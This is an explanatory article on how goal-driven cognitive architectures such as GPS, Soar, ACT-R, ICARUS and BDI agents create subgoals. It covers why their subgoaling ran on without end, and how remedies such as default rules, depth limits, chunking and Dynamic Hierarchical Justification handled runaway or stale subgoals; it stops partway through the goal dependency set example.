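# What decades of running goal-driven cognitive architectures revealed about autonomous goal pursuit

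## What is a goal-driven cognitive architecture, and how does it set its own subgoals?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes on which many task programs can run. Researchers build one as a basis for general intelligence, a model of the human mind, or both. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as the task-independent machinery that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, and names Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used examples. The term comes from computer hardware. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, compare an architecture to a processor and its memory, whose behaviour depends on the loaded program. Similarly, Soar cannot solve any problem until a programmer adds rules.

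A cognitive architecture is goal-driven when it starts from a top-level goal and sets subgoals to reach it. Since the 1980s, researchers have run these architectures on puzzles, expert-system tasks, robots and large simulations, and have recorded how goal pursuit went wrong. Agents created subgoals without end, kept subgoals after the reasons for them were gone, forgot goals, or undid one goal while working on another. These records matter again because language-model agents also break their tasks into subgoals. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions in a loop, with tools and stored notes.

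### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program that set its own subgoals, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the desired one, found a difference, and looked up an operator (an action) that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator's conditions held, GPS applied it and compared again. If a condition did not hold, GPS made meeting that condition a subgoal and repeated the procedure on it.

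Suppose three toy blocks are on a table, with block C on block A and block B standing alone, and a program's goal is to have A on B. The difference is that A is not on B, and the operator that removes it is "move A onto B". That operator requires A to be clear, but C is on top of it, so the program suspends the operator and makes "clear A" a subgoal. The difference is now that C is on A, and the operator that removes it is "move C to the table". Nothing prevents that move, so the program moves C, then returns to the suspended operator and moves A onto B.

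The only reason to clear A is to move it, and the only reason to move it is to get it onto B. If somebody put A on B by hand, the subgoal of clearing A would be unnecessary. GPS worked on problems represented inside the machine, where nobody could make such a change.

### Rules, working memory and operators in Soar

*The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the work that led from GPS through problem spaces and production systems to Soar. Soar has existed as running software since mid-1982 (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, *Soar*, 1987).

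Soar stores its skills as production rules, which are if-then rules that act when their conditions match working memory. Working memory is the agent's current record of its situation, goals and intermediate results. Each entry is a triple, which could record that object B1 has the name A, or that B1 is on top of T1. If blocks A and B are both clear, a rule might suggest an operator that moves A onto B.

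Soar fires all matching rules in parallel, whereas many rule-based systems pick one to run. Soar instead chooses among operators, which are units of action or thought, such as turning a robot or adding two numbers. Only one operator can be current in a given state. Some rules propose operators, and others create preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, that either of two would do, or that a third is ruled out. A fixed, task-independent procedure uses these preferences to select an operator, and other rules then carry it out.

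The Soar manual divides each decision cycle into five phases. In the input phase, new sensory data enter working memory. In the proposal phase, rules interpret the data and propose and compare operators, in waves that continue until no more rules start or stop matching. In the decision phase, Soar selects an operator or detects that it cannot. In the application phase, rules apply the selected operator by changing working memory, and in the output phase Soar sends any commands to the environment.

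The results of these rules last for different lengths of time. A proposal or a simple inference disappears as soon as the conditions behind it stop matching. A change that an operator makes stays until something removes it, because the change can make its own conditions false. For example, placing A on B requires B to be clear, but B is no longer clear once A is on it. If the change lasted only while B was clear, it would be undone immediately.

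### Impasses and universal subgoaling

The decision phase fails when the agent's knowledge does not determine what to do next. Soar's builders call this an impasse. The manual lists four types, one of which, the no-change impasse, has two forms.

| Impasse | When it arises | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators are acceptable and no preference separates them | Preferences that favour one, rule out the others or make them all indifferent |
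| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other: A is better than B, and B is better than A | A preference that requires one operator or rejects its rivals |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one | Withdrawal of the clashing preferences; adding more does not help |
| No-change (state) | No acceptable operator is available | A proposal for a new operator |
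| No-change (operator) | An operator is selected but the agent's rules do not complete it | Rules or smaller operators that carry it out, a change that withdraws it, or a preferred rival |

The list of impasse types has varied over the years. In 1987 Newell and colleagues listed a "rejection" impasse where the manual now has constraint failure, and Laird combines ties and conflicts to get three types. Not every impasse reflects a gap in knowledge. An operator no-change also occurs when a robot has started an action that takes several cycles to finish, and the usual response then is to wait.

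When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a workspace whose goal is to resolve that impasse. The substate contains a description of the impasse and a link to the state above. Within it, rules again propose operators and the decision procedure selects one. Any further impasse creates another substate, forming a stack with the top-level goal at the top and the newest impasse at the bottom. Rules continue to match at every level, so a change in a higher state can resolve an impasse while Soar is still working on it below.

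John Laird's 1983 doctoral thesis named this idea universal subgoaling. In GPS, subgoals arose at particular points in one method, whereas under universal subgoaling any decision the system cannot make directly can become a goal, with all of the system's problem-solving ability available for it. Newell and colleagues illustrate the range with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. A subgoal can be to choose among three possible slides, work out how to perform a slide, judge how good the resulting board is, or make an illegal slide legal. In *The Soar Architecture*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986) set out six requirements for universal subgoaling and check Soar against them.

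Under a separate principle, automatic subgoaling, the Soar architecture itself creates the goals, and only in response to impasses. A rule can propose an operator, but it cannot directly open or close a substate. Newell and colleagues considered this the most novel feature of the design. Together, the two principles allow Soar to treat its own control decisions as problems, and to treat the decisions within those problems the same way. Neither principle limits how deep this nesting can go.

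### A tie in the blocks world

The manual's standard example starts with blocks A, B and C side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. Six moves are possible at the start, since each block can go onto either of the other two. The program supplied with the manual marks these moves as indifferent, so Soar picks one at random and no impasse arises. Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, advises programmers to declare options indifferent only when they know the options are equally good, not when they merely don't know which is best. Without the indifferent preferences, the six proposals tie, which causes an impasse.

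Soar then opens a substate, where it records that the impasse is a tie and lists the six tied moves. A general set of selection rules that comes with Soar proposes one evaluation operator for each move. These operators do have indifferent preferences, because the order of evaluation seldom matters and because choosing which move to evaluate first would otherwise cause another tie.

Suppose that Soar starts with "B onto C". No rule directly gives the value of this move, so Soar opens a second substate beneath the first. It copies the original state into this substate, selects a copy of the move, rejects the competing moves and applies the chosen one. This moves the block in the copy and leaves the original state unchanged. The copy must be deep enough to keep the two states separate. In the tutorial's task of measuring water with two jugs, a shallow copy would share its jugs with the original,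 so filling a jug in the copy would also fill it in the agent's record of the actual situation.

The programmer also has to specify how to score the imagined result. Suppose the score is the number of blocks that are where they belong, with everything beneath them also in place. The starting position scores 1, since C is already on the table. Moving B onto C scores 2. Moving A onto B, A onto C or B onto A leaves the score at 1, and moving C anywhere lowers it to 0. The selection rules turn these scores into preferences, including that "B onto C" is better than each of the other moves.

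Those preferences belong to the state above, so they remain after the substate in which they arose is gone. The decision procedure can now select the single winning option, and the architecture deletes the substate and everything in it except the results. The agent makes the move only after this. Soar can also store the outcome as a new rule, through a learning method called chunking, so that the same tie need not occur again.

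With B on C, three moves are possible, and they also tie. If Soar happens to try "A onto B" first, the copied state matches the goal, the rules create a best preference for that move, and the impasse ends before Soar tests the other two.

Soar can settle a tie in a substate and still choose badly. If the score only counted blocks resting on the right neighbour, "A onto B" would rate as highly as "B onto C" at the start. Soar could then pick "A onto B" and would have to take A off again before moving B. A tie can also end without any evaluation. In Laird's example, a person removes all the blocks but one while the agent is still deliberating. Soar retracts the proposals for the missing blocks, which leaves a single operator, and removes the substate.

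### Subgoals in ACT-R, ICARUS and BDI agents

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R. Researchers use it mainly to model human behaviour, whereas they use Soar mainly to build AI agents, as Laird explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each holding at most one small bundle of facts, and one buffer holds the current goal. Only one rule fires at a time, and models of human behaviour allow about 50 milliseconds for each firing. Rules create the subgoals. In Act*, the forerunner of ACT-R, rules built a hierarchy of goals, and the architecture removed each completed subgoal and moved on to the next. Later versions of ACT-R replaced this goal stack.

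ICARUS, which Pat Langley and colleagues designed for physical agents, has one long-term store for concepts, which describe situations, and another for skills, which describe how to bring situations about. A skill can list subgoals, and on each cycle ICARUS searches for a path from the current goal down through the skills to an action it can take immediately. When no such path exists, it uses means-ends analysis. It may pick a skill that would achieve the goal and make that skill's unmet start condition a subgoal. If it has no suitable skill, it can break the goal into the simpler conditions that define it and work on those that do not yet hold.

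Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents take their name from an account of human planning by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Such an agent selects some of its desires as intentions and keeps them until a stated condition for dropping them is met. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System of the 1980s was the model for later BDI software. The programmer supplies a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the circumstances in which it applies and a body of steps, which can be actions or subgoals. A plan for the block tower might have the body "achieve B on C, then achieve A on B". When execution reaches a subgoal, the interpreter searches the library for a plan that fits the current circumstances and adds it to the intention.

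The systems differ in where their subgoals come from. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1989 that Soar generates subgoals from the impasses its architecture can detect, while Act* generates them through the deliberate action of its rules. BDI agents resemble Act* in this respect, since their subgoals come from plans that a programmer wrote. ICARUS uses both sources.

Soar creates subgoals automatically, but a programmer can plan them in advance. For example, a programmer who wants a robot to fetch things can write an abstract operator named "fetch" and deliberately leave out any rule that performs it directly. When Soar selects this operator, it reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where the programmer's rules propose finding the object, going to it and picking it up.

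The difference still affects what happens when a subgoal should end. Newell and colleagues argued in 1987 that it is practical for Soar to monitor every active goal because the architecture created them all and has a record of the impasse behind each one. They added that few AI systems attempted this because it took so many resources. The drawback of Soar's approach is that any gap in the rules can create a subgoal that nobody foresaw. An agent whose subgoals come from its plans pursues only the kinds of subgoal that somebody wrote down, but if the plan doesn't test whether a subgoal still makes sense, the agent may keep pursuing it after it no longer does.

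### The kinds of evidence

Much of what is known about these failures comes from manuals and technical descriptions, which are precise about mechanisms. A safeguard in a manual usually means that the architecture's builders had met or expected a difficulty, but these documents rarely record how often it arose. Researchers have filled part of that gap with controlled comparisons, running the same agent with and without a given mechanism, mostly in small artificial worlds where they can count steps and errors.

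Other evidence comes from models fitted to human data, mostly built in ACT-R. These models are meant to reproduce human behavior, so forgetting a goal may count as a success, because people forget goals too. Reports from deployments describe agents in more realistic settings, including robots, computer games and distributed simulations, but usually lack a comparison group.

In early tests, Newell and colleagues ran Soar on more than a dozen toy problems and on partial versions of working expert systems, including about a quarter of R1, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. They acknowledged that these tasks were not a systematic sample of what Soar was meant to do. Their 1987 list of missing features includes interaction with an external task environment, so little could change during these early tasks unless the program changed it.

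## Why did subgoaling run on without end, and what stopped it?

Because Soar treats the decisions inside a subgoal like any others, an agent that knows nothing useful about the subgoal will get stuck there too, create another subgoal, and get stuck again. An agent can also know how to make progress but have so many possibilities to try that it never finishes. Soar's builders used built-in rules and fixed limits to deal with these problems. They also gave Soar a way to learn from its subgoals so it would not have to repeat them, but this learning had drawbacks.

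### The no-change regress

Suppose a programmer gives Soar the three blocks and the tower goal from the earlier example, but forgets the rule that proposes moves. In the decision phase Soar has nothing to select, so it reaches a state no-change impasse and creates a substate. A rule could respond to the impasse, for example by proposing an operator that asks a person for help, but this agent has none. The substate has no operator to select either, so Soar reaches another state no-change impasse and creates a second substate below the first.

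The second substate differs from the first only in its name and in the state it links to. A rule that did not match in the first will normally not match in the second, and the same is true at every level below. The stack grows by one substate per decision cycle. No level can produce a result, because no level has an operator. Giving the rules more time would not help, because Soar creates a substate only after every matching rule has fired.

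*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1989) describes this endless subgoaling as a "bottomless pit" of subgoals without content. The agent can escape if new sensory data allow a rule to propose a move in the top state, which makes all the subgoals below it unnecessary. This can't happen in a closed puzzle, where no such data arrive.

Ties can cause a similar regress. When moves tie, Soar creates operators to evaluate them. If these operators didn't have indifferent preferences, they would tie as well, Soar would create further operators to evaluate them, and it would never try a move.

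### Lookahead that multiplies

Lookahead search does make progress, but the work can grow too fast for the agent to finish. Suppose every position in a task offers three moves, the goal is four steps away, and the agent can judge a position only by whether it is the goal. The three moves tie, so Soar tries the first on a copy of the state. There it finds three more moves, which also tie, and evaluating each of those requires another copy and leads to another tie.

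In the worst case, Soar evaluates 3 moves at the first step, 9 at the second, 27 at the third and 81 at the fourth, for a total of 120. With *b* moves per position and *d* steps, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. For three moves and ten steps, it is 88,572. Soar may finish much sooner, because a move that leads to the goal is rated best and the default rules pass this result up the stack. The 120 evaluations determine only the first real move. If Soar keeps nothing from the search, it may need another 39 evaluations for the next move, then 12, then 3.

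An agent that can score each intermediate position as soon as a move produces it needs only three evaluations per step, or 12 for four steps. Soar's eight-puzzle program did this, giving a slide 1 point for putting a tile in its proper place, 0 if the tile was out of place before and after, and −1 for moving a tile out of its proper place.

As in the blocks example, each imagined move adds two substates to the stack, one for the tie and one for the evaluation. A trace of the eight puzzle that Newell and colleagues published in 1987 shows the same pair, and any new tie adds another pair below it. If the top state is level 1, the *d*th imagined move takes place at level 2*d* + 1. A limit of 23 levels allows 11 imagined moves, and a limit of 100 allows 49.

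Fewer moves fit if some need their own subgoals. Rosenbloom and colleagues had Soar subtract 3 from 22 with simple operators, all of which it considered in every state. When the operators tied, Soar opened one subgoal to choose among them and a second to evaluate "write the difference". It then needed a third, because it could not take 3 from 2 until it had borrowed from the next column.

A depth limit does little to limit total work. Soar explores one branch at a time and removes the substates of a finished evaluation before it starts the next, so different branches reuse the same levels. With three moves per position, an 11-step search fits within 23 levels but can require 265,719 evaluations. The 1986 version of Soar could also pursue several operators in parallel, each with its own subgoals. *Soar User's Manual* (Laird, 1986) warns that this can make the number of active subgoals grow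 exponentially, so that the goal stack is a tree.

### Default rules

Early versions of Soar had default rules for responding to every type of impasse. Newell and colleagues counted 52 of them in 1987, and Rosenbloom and colleagues counted 55 two years later, 33 of which set up lookahead search. Newell and colleagues wrote that without these rules or other knowledge of the task, Soar could fall into an "infinitely deep series of impasses".

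To work on a goal at that time, Soar first had to select a problem space, which is a set of possible states and the operators that lead from one to another. If no rule suggested a problem space for a subgoal, Soar reached another impasse. The default rules treated this as a sign that the agent could not resolve the impasse above it, and they rejected the choice that had led there. This made the agent backtrack instead of creating deeper subgoals. For example, if an agent selected the operator "fetch" but had no means of carrying it out, the rules eventually rejected "fetch" and Soar could select something else. If every operator failed in a state, the rules rejected the state, and Soar could go back to an earlier one.

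If Soar could not select a problem space for the top-level goal, there was nothing left to reject, and a default rule halted the program. The troubleshooting table in Laird's manual describes the symptom as two goals followed by a message that Soar must terminate. Probably the programmer has loaded only the default rules, or the rule that sets up the task did not fire. The default rule therefore stopped an agent without task knowledge after one subgoal, whereas a depth limit of 23 would let it fill the stack first. The message also gave the programmer a better idea of where to look for the fault.

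When an operator could not apply in the current state, another ten default rules set up a search for a state in which it could, much as GPS did. This could have caused a regress, because Soar retried the operator in each new state, and if it still did not apply, the default response would have been another subgoal with the same aim. One of the rules therefore rejected the operator if retrying it led to a further subgoal, and the search continued from there with other operators.

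When evaluation failed to resolve a tie, Soar's default rules gave all the tied options the same low rating, so that Soar could pick any of them. When it failed to resolve a conflict, they rejected the conflicting options. This kept the agent running, but a choice made this way was no better than a guess. Programmers could override the defaults with rules for their own task.

### Limits on depth, elaboration and waiting

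The current Soar command reference describes several limits that do not depend on rules. One is a maximum goal depth, and Soar halts when the stack reaches it. The reference's tables give this maximum as 23, although the accompanying text gives the initial value as 100. The stated reason for the limit is "to prevent getting stuck in an infinite recursive loop", which can come from something the programmer did deliberately or from a bug, "such as dropping inadvertently to state-no-change impasses". Laird's 1986 list of global variables has no limit of this kind.

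Another setting limits each phase to 100 elaboration cycles, or waves of rule firing. The stated reason is again "to prevent getting stuck in infinite loops", but these loops occur among rules and need no subgoals. For example, a rule might add a record that a lamp is on whenever working memory has no such record. Adding the record makes the rule's condition false, so Soar withdraws the record, and the rule fires again. After 100 cycles Soar prints a warning and goes on to the next phase, even if more rules are ready to fire.

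The elaboration cap was already 100 in 1986, when Laird advised programmers who kept reaching it to look for a rule whose actions satisfied its own conditions. Some programs reach the cap without a bug because they need more than 100 cycles. If Soar moves on at the cap before a rule has proposed the right operator, it may reach an impasse that a few more cycles would have prevented.

The third setting, wait-snc, makes the agent wait at a state no-change impasse instead of creating a substate. According to the command reference, in some systems "a state-no-change may represent a wait state rather than an impasse". For example, a robot waiting for a door to open doesn't need a subgoal. With the setting on, Soar repeats its decision cycle until something changes. The setting has no effect on ties, so it doesn't prevent runaway lookahead. An agent that lacks a rule it needs will also wait forever,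 and it will never reach the depth limit because its stack doesn't grow. But if the user has told Soar to run until it produces output, Soar stops by default after 15 cycles without output.

None of these limits gives the agent the knowledge it was missing. The 1986 version had a command for removing a subgoal by hand, but Laird noted that Soar would create an identical subgoal at its next decision unless the user also added rules or working-memory entries. Restarting has the same weakness, because the command that resets a halted agent empties working memory but doesn't change the rules, so the agent will reach the same impasse if it faces the same situation. A depth limit, like a step limit in current agent software, saves computing time and alerts somebody to a problem, but it also stops some agents that were making progress, such as one that needed to look 12 moves ahead.

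### The General Problem Solver's progress tests

*GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (George Ernst and Allen Newell, 1969) describes two tests that GPS applied to the content of its subgoals. GPS compared new subgoals with earlier ones so that it would not repeat one it had already tried. It also used a ranking of differences from easy to hard, and rejected a subgoal if its difference was harder than the one in the goal above it.

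The Tower of Hanoi shows how the ranking works. In this puzzle the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A larger disk counts as a harder difference. To move the largest disk, GPS may set a subgoal of moving a smaller one out of the way, but while working on the smaller disk it may not set a subgoal of moving the largest.

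If a problem allows only a finite number of different subgoals, a chain that never repeats one has to end. A test for repeated subgoals could also detect Soar's no-change regress at the second substate, provided it ignored the names of the states. Otherwise, "resolve the impasse in state 1" and "resolve the impasse in state 2" would look like different goals. The ranking test rejects subgoals that look harder than the goals they serve, so it fails on problems that can only be solved through such a subgoal.

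Soar had a narrower safeguard against repetition, a default rule that prevented it from applying the same operator twice to the same state in pursuit of the same goal. It could still return to an old position by a different route. Newell and colleagues wrote that infinite loops did not arise in the eight puzzle because Soar chose at random between competing slides. Random choice makes an endless loop very unlikely, but the search can still visit the same position many times. They also added a rule for this puzzle that gave the lowest rating to undoing the previous slide.

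### Chunking as a cure for repeated subgoals

A small amount of knowledge about which options to prefer can greatly reduce search. Newell and colleagues showed this with R1-Soar, their partial version of the computer-configuration system R1. On one small order, a version without such knowledge about configuration needed 1,731 decision cycles and about 29 minutes. Adding two rules reduced this to 243 cycles and about 4 minutes, and adding eight more reduced it to 150 cycles and 2.5 minutes. The researchers were surprised that so few rules were enough.

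Soar can create such rules itself through chunking. While Soar works on a subgoal, it records which working-memory entries each rule matched and which it created. When the subgoal ends, Soar traces the results back through these records to entries that existed before the subgoal began. Those earlier entries become the conditions of a new rule, and the results become its actions. Soar also replaces the identifiers of particular objects with variables, so the rule can apply to other objects. The next time the conditions hold, the rule supplies the results immediately and the impasse does not occur.

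In the eight puzzle, for example, Soar opened a subgoal to evaluate a downward slide and gave it a score of 1. The rules in the subgoal checked that the tile would end up in its proper cell, but did not check the tile's number. The rule Soar learned therefore gives a score of 1 to any slide that puts a tile in its proper cell.

Soar examined 20 positions when it solved one eight-puzzle problem without learning. With learning on, it examined 15, because rules learned from the early moves helped with later ones. When it solved the same problem again, it examined only 10, the number on the path to the solution. After practising on a different eight-puzzle problem instead, it examined 16. The results for the R1-Soar order follow the same pattern.

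| Guidance rules added by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Rules learned | Decisions on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

The figure of 7 comes from running the same order again, so it measures how well Soar remembers a solution, not how well it handles a new order. Newell and colleagues also ran a larger version of R1-Soar on 15 orders. Without learning, the orders took 1,583 decisions in total. The total was 812 after one pass with learning and 261 after a second. In this test Soar learned only from subgoals that had no subgoals beneath them. A rule learned from a higher subgoal covers more of the task, but its conditions are more specific, so it is less likely to apply to anything except an identical order.

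Chunking does not help with the no-change regress, because Soar builds a rule from the results of a subgoal, and the substates in that regress have none. One condition for learning in Laird's manual is that the new rule must have at least one action, which is meant to prevent Soar from learning from an empty subgoal. Chunking helps when an agent can solve a subgoal but would otherwise have to solve it many times.

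Learning also preserves mistakes. Newell and colleagues note that if the scoring method for the eight puzzle is imperfect, the learned rules will have the same faults. In the subtraction program, Rosenbloom and colleagues used a goal test that checked whether every column had an answer, but not whether the answer was right. A lookahead search could therefore succeed with a wrong method, and Soar would have learned that method. To avoid this, they advised Soar which operator to evaluate first. Soar then needed only one or two learned rules per operator to choose correctly in all multi-column problems with positive answers. It kept learning separate rules for particular pairs of digits, which gradually built up a subtraction table.

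### Expensive rules and the utility problem

Learning slows Soar down even before it uses any of the new rules. According to Laird, the 1986 version ran about 25% faster with learning off. It ran roughly another 8% faster if the user ruled out learning for the whole run, because Soar then did not have to keep the records used for chunking.

Matching the rules that Soar has learned can take more computing resources. Soar tracks every way a rule's conditions could match working memory, including partial matches. If one condition matches 100 objects and another independently matches 100 more, there are 10,000 combinations. In *Debugging guidance*, Marinier tells other Soar programmers to start worrying when a rule has tens of thousands of partial matches. This advice applies to both learned and hand-written rules. In one rare case, an agent appeared to stop suddenly because Soar was using up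 memory as fast as it could until it crashed.

Chunking can produce such rules because one learned rule may combine the conditions of a whole search. Newell and colleagues had already found a version of the problem in rules that copied the unchanged parts of a state. A slide in the eight puzzle changes two cells and leaves seven unchanged. If a learned rule had seven interchangeable conditions for copying those cells, it could match in 7! = 5,040 ways. Soar avoided this by creating a separate rule that copied one item at a time. The 1986 version also did not learn any rule with more than 200 conditions.

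Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom analysed the general problem in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990). One of their tasks was to find a route between points on a grid. A rule that Soar learns from an eight-step route might have eight conditions in a row, each requiring one point to be next to another. If every point has four neighbours, Soar may have to consider up to 4⁸ = 65,536 chains of points to match the rule. Matching may then take longer than the original search would have.

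The solution was to allow each attribute of an object only one value. Instead of four values for "next to", a grid point could have one neighbour to the north, one to the east, and so on. Each condition then leads to at most one point, so the work of matching grows in proportion to the number of conditions instead of exponentially. But the rules become less general. A rule for going north and then east no longer covers going east and then north, so Soar has to learn more rules.

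Even a rule that is quick to check can slow an agent down if it rarely applies. Steven Minton studied this utility problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that also learned rules from its own problem solving. His *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988) defines a rule's utility as the average time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the average time spent matching it. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies on one check in 50, and takes 5 milliseconds to check. It saves an average of only 4 milliseconds per check, so the program would be faster without it. PRODIGY estimated the utility of its learned rules and discarded those that took more time to match than they saved.

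Robert Doorenbos instead made very large sets of rules faster to match. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), he studied several systems, one of which had learned 113,938 rules. With standard matching methods, the systems slowed down as they learned, partly because each change in working memory affected more and more rules. Doorenbos changed the matching method to skip work on conditions that could not currently lead to a match. Two of the systems could then learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. This was a good answer to the worry that an agent would eventually know too many rules to run, but a single rule with tens of thousands of partial matches is still slow to process. Soar still has a setting that limits how many rules the agent can learn in one decision cycle.

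### Overgeneral rules

Soar can also learn a wrong rule from a subgoal it solved correctly, when the rule leaves out a condition that mattered. *Overgeneralization During Knowledge Compilation in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) is about this problem, and Laird's manual from the same year describes how it arises.

One cause is an exception that did not come up during learning. Suppose an agent works out in a subgoal how to stack one block on another. It also has a rule, used only in such subgoals, that forbids stacking anything on a pyramid. There is no pyramid this time, so that rule does not fire, Soar has no record of it, and the rule Soar learns does not exclude pyramids. When the agent later meets a pyramid, the learned rule applies at once, so Soar never enters the subgoal where the rule against stacking on pyramids could fire.

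Another cause is testing that something is absent from the subgoal. An agent might write a warning in the substate whenever a shelf is weak, then choose a shelf because it has no warning. That choice depends on the shelf's strength, a fact that existed before the subgoal began. Soar could not trace the missing warning back to that fact, so the learned rule would recommend weak shelves too.

When Soar learned a rule from a search, it also left out most of the preferences that had guided the search, on the assumption that preferences affect how quickly it finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. This assumption was false for some programs. Suppose a route planner rejects every step through a locked door, but its final test checks only whether the route reaches the destination. All the routes it finds avoid locked doors, but a rule learned from one of them may omit the condition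 that the doors are unlocked.

In the 15 R1-Soar orders, Newell and colleagues saw some overgeneral rules send the search down the wrong path. Soar lost time but recovered, because the rules had only affected which option it tried first, and it could still discover the mistake and try another. A learned rule that directly supplies the result of an operator is more dangerous, because Soar may accept the result without further checks. In 1987, they still listed recovery from overgeneralisation as a missing feature.

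Laird suggested a way to limit the damage from learned rules that apply where they shouldn't. If a program can test whether a result is valid, the programmer keeps that final test outside the subgoal, so that it does not become part of the learned rule. The rule then only suggests candidates, and Soar accepts only those that pass the test. If a candidate fails, Soar goes back to solving the subgoal. The drawback is that such a rule often produces several candidates where one would do.

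## Why did agents keep pursuing subgoals whose reasons had lapsed?

When researchers moved Soar from closed puzzles to robots and flight simulators, the facts behind a subgoal could change while the agent was still working on it. Soar removed some of these subgoals automatically but kept others, and the agent went on acting on facts that were no longer true.

A subgoal is stale if an agent still pursues it after the reasons for it have changed. The Soar manual gives the example of an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place, partly because it has enough power. The robot stores this decision in a subgoal. Its power reserves then fail, and the new reading appears in working memory. If no rule connects the reading to the stored decision, the robot keeps travelling.

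### How a conclusion outlives its reasons

Soar withdraws a simple inference when its conditions stop matching. But a conclusion that an operator has stored persists until a rule removes it or Soar deletes the subgoal that contains it, so it can become stale.

Agents need persistent conclusions for counting, because each new total replaces the one the agent calculated it from. They also need persistent conclusions to reason about imagined situations and to remember things they can no longer see.

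Soar partly guarded against outdated subgoals by recording the facts that led to the impasse behind each subgoal and removing the subgoal if one of those facts changed. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) calls this fixed hierarchical justification, because Soar did not update the record while the agent worked on the subgoal. If the agent later relied on a fact outside the record, such as one that did not exist when the subgoal began, Soar kept the subgoal even when that fact changed.

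Wray and Laird describe how this could affect the simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar, a large air-combat program. When the rules of engagement permit deadly force, a pilot agent attacks offensively if friendly aircraft equal or outnumber enemy aircraft, and defensively if they do not. To choose, it counts the combatant aircraft on each side. If it counts three enemy aircraft and two friendly ones, it begins a defensive attack. If one enemy aircraft then flees, the numbers are equal and the agent should switch to an offensive attack, but its stored enemy count is still three. It continues the defensive attack, while other friendly agents may be acting on the expectation that it has switched.

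The same fault had occurred in an experimental blocks-world program. An agent holding block 2 found an empty space on the table and stored the conclusion that it was empty. Block 3 then moved into that space. The agent had rules against putting one block where another already was, but it relied on its stored conclusion and tried to put block 2 there anyway.

Agents could also act on a subgoal too early, before they had finished working out the higher-level situation, as *Ensuring Reasoning Consistency in Hierarchical Architectures* (Wray and Laird, 1998) describes. The current version of Soar works through its states from the top down in each phase, so rules in a higher state finish firing before rules in a lower one start.

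### Rules, single conclusions or whole subgoals

One remedy is to write rules that look for each inconsistency and remove the outdated conclusion. The pilot would need a rule that discards the count, and anything concluded from it, when an aircraft leaves. The programmer has to foresee every change in a higher goal that could undermine a conclusion in a lower one. TacAir-Soar had more than 450 subtasks and sometimes stacked more than ten of them at once. Wray and Laird found that these rules took a long time to write and were still incomplete, and that the resulting agents failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. The rules also undid much of the benefit of dividing a task into parts, because a programmer could no longer work on one part without thinking about the others.

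Other systems limited what a subtask could store or use. Theo, an architecture developed by Tom Mitchell and colleagues, had no persistent conclusions, so it could not become inconsistent in this way, but it generally could not retain past observations either. In the Procedural Reasoning System, a programmer listed the facts that had to remain true during a subtask, and the system dropped the subtask when one of them changed. This works if the subtask never relies on a fact outside the list. A longer list is safer, but it makes the system drop subtasks because of changes that rarely matter.

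*Maintaining Consistency in Hierarchical Reasoning* (Wray and Laird, 1998) introduced two remedies built into the architecture. Under one of them, assumption justification, Soar records the higher-level facts behind each persistent conclusion and retracts the conclusion only if those facts change. This is the most precise remedy, but it requires a lot of bookkeeping. If an agent raises its count from two to three because of a new sighting, and the sighting turns out to be irrelevant, Soar has to restore the count of two, so it must keep the old value in memory. Before Soar retracts a conclusion, it must also check whether the conclusion has gained a second set of reasons since the agent stored it.

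Members of the Soar group at the University of Michigan built this version and tested it in Air-Soar, a flight simulator. It needed at least twice as much time as the original agent. Its memory use also kept growing during a subtask, and some subtasks lasted for minutes while the aircraft completed a manoeuvre. Wray and Laird called the results "strongly discouraging" and abandoned the method.

Their other remedy, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, keeps one list of facts for the whole subgoal and adds to it as the agent works. If any fact on the list changes, Soar deletes the subgoal and everything in it. Soar doesn't need to restore old values or look for alternative reasons, because it keeps only the results it has already passed to a higher state.

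The difference in work grows with the size of the subgoal. In the worst case, the work of justifying *n* separate items is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *n*, which is 5,050 for 100 items. With a single list, Soar inspects each item only once, so the work is proportional to *n*, which is 100 in this example.

### The goal dependency set

Soar has used Dynamic Hierarchical Justification since version 8. The manual calls the list of facts the goal dependency set. Soar updates it whenever an operator stores a persistent conclusion in a subgoal, and what it adds depends on what the agent used to reach that conclusion:

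- If the agent used a fact from a higher state, Soar adds that fact.
- If it used a temporary conclusion from within the subgoal, Soar traces that conclusion back to the higher-level facts behind it and adds those.
- If it used a persistent conclusion from within the subgoal, Soar adds nothing, because the facts behind that conclusion are already in the set.

Suppose the exploration robot's top state contains four facts: power is sufficient, the bridge is open, the north site is unexplored and the light is poor. In a subgoal for choosing a destination, a rule infers that the north site is reachable because power is sufficient and the bridge is open. This conclusion is temporary, so the dependency set remains empty.

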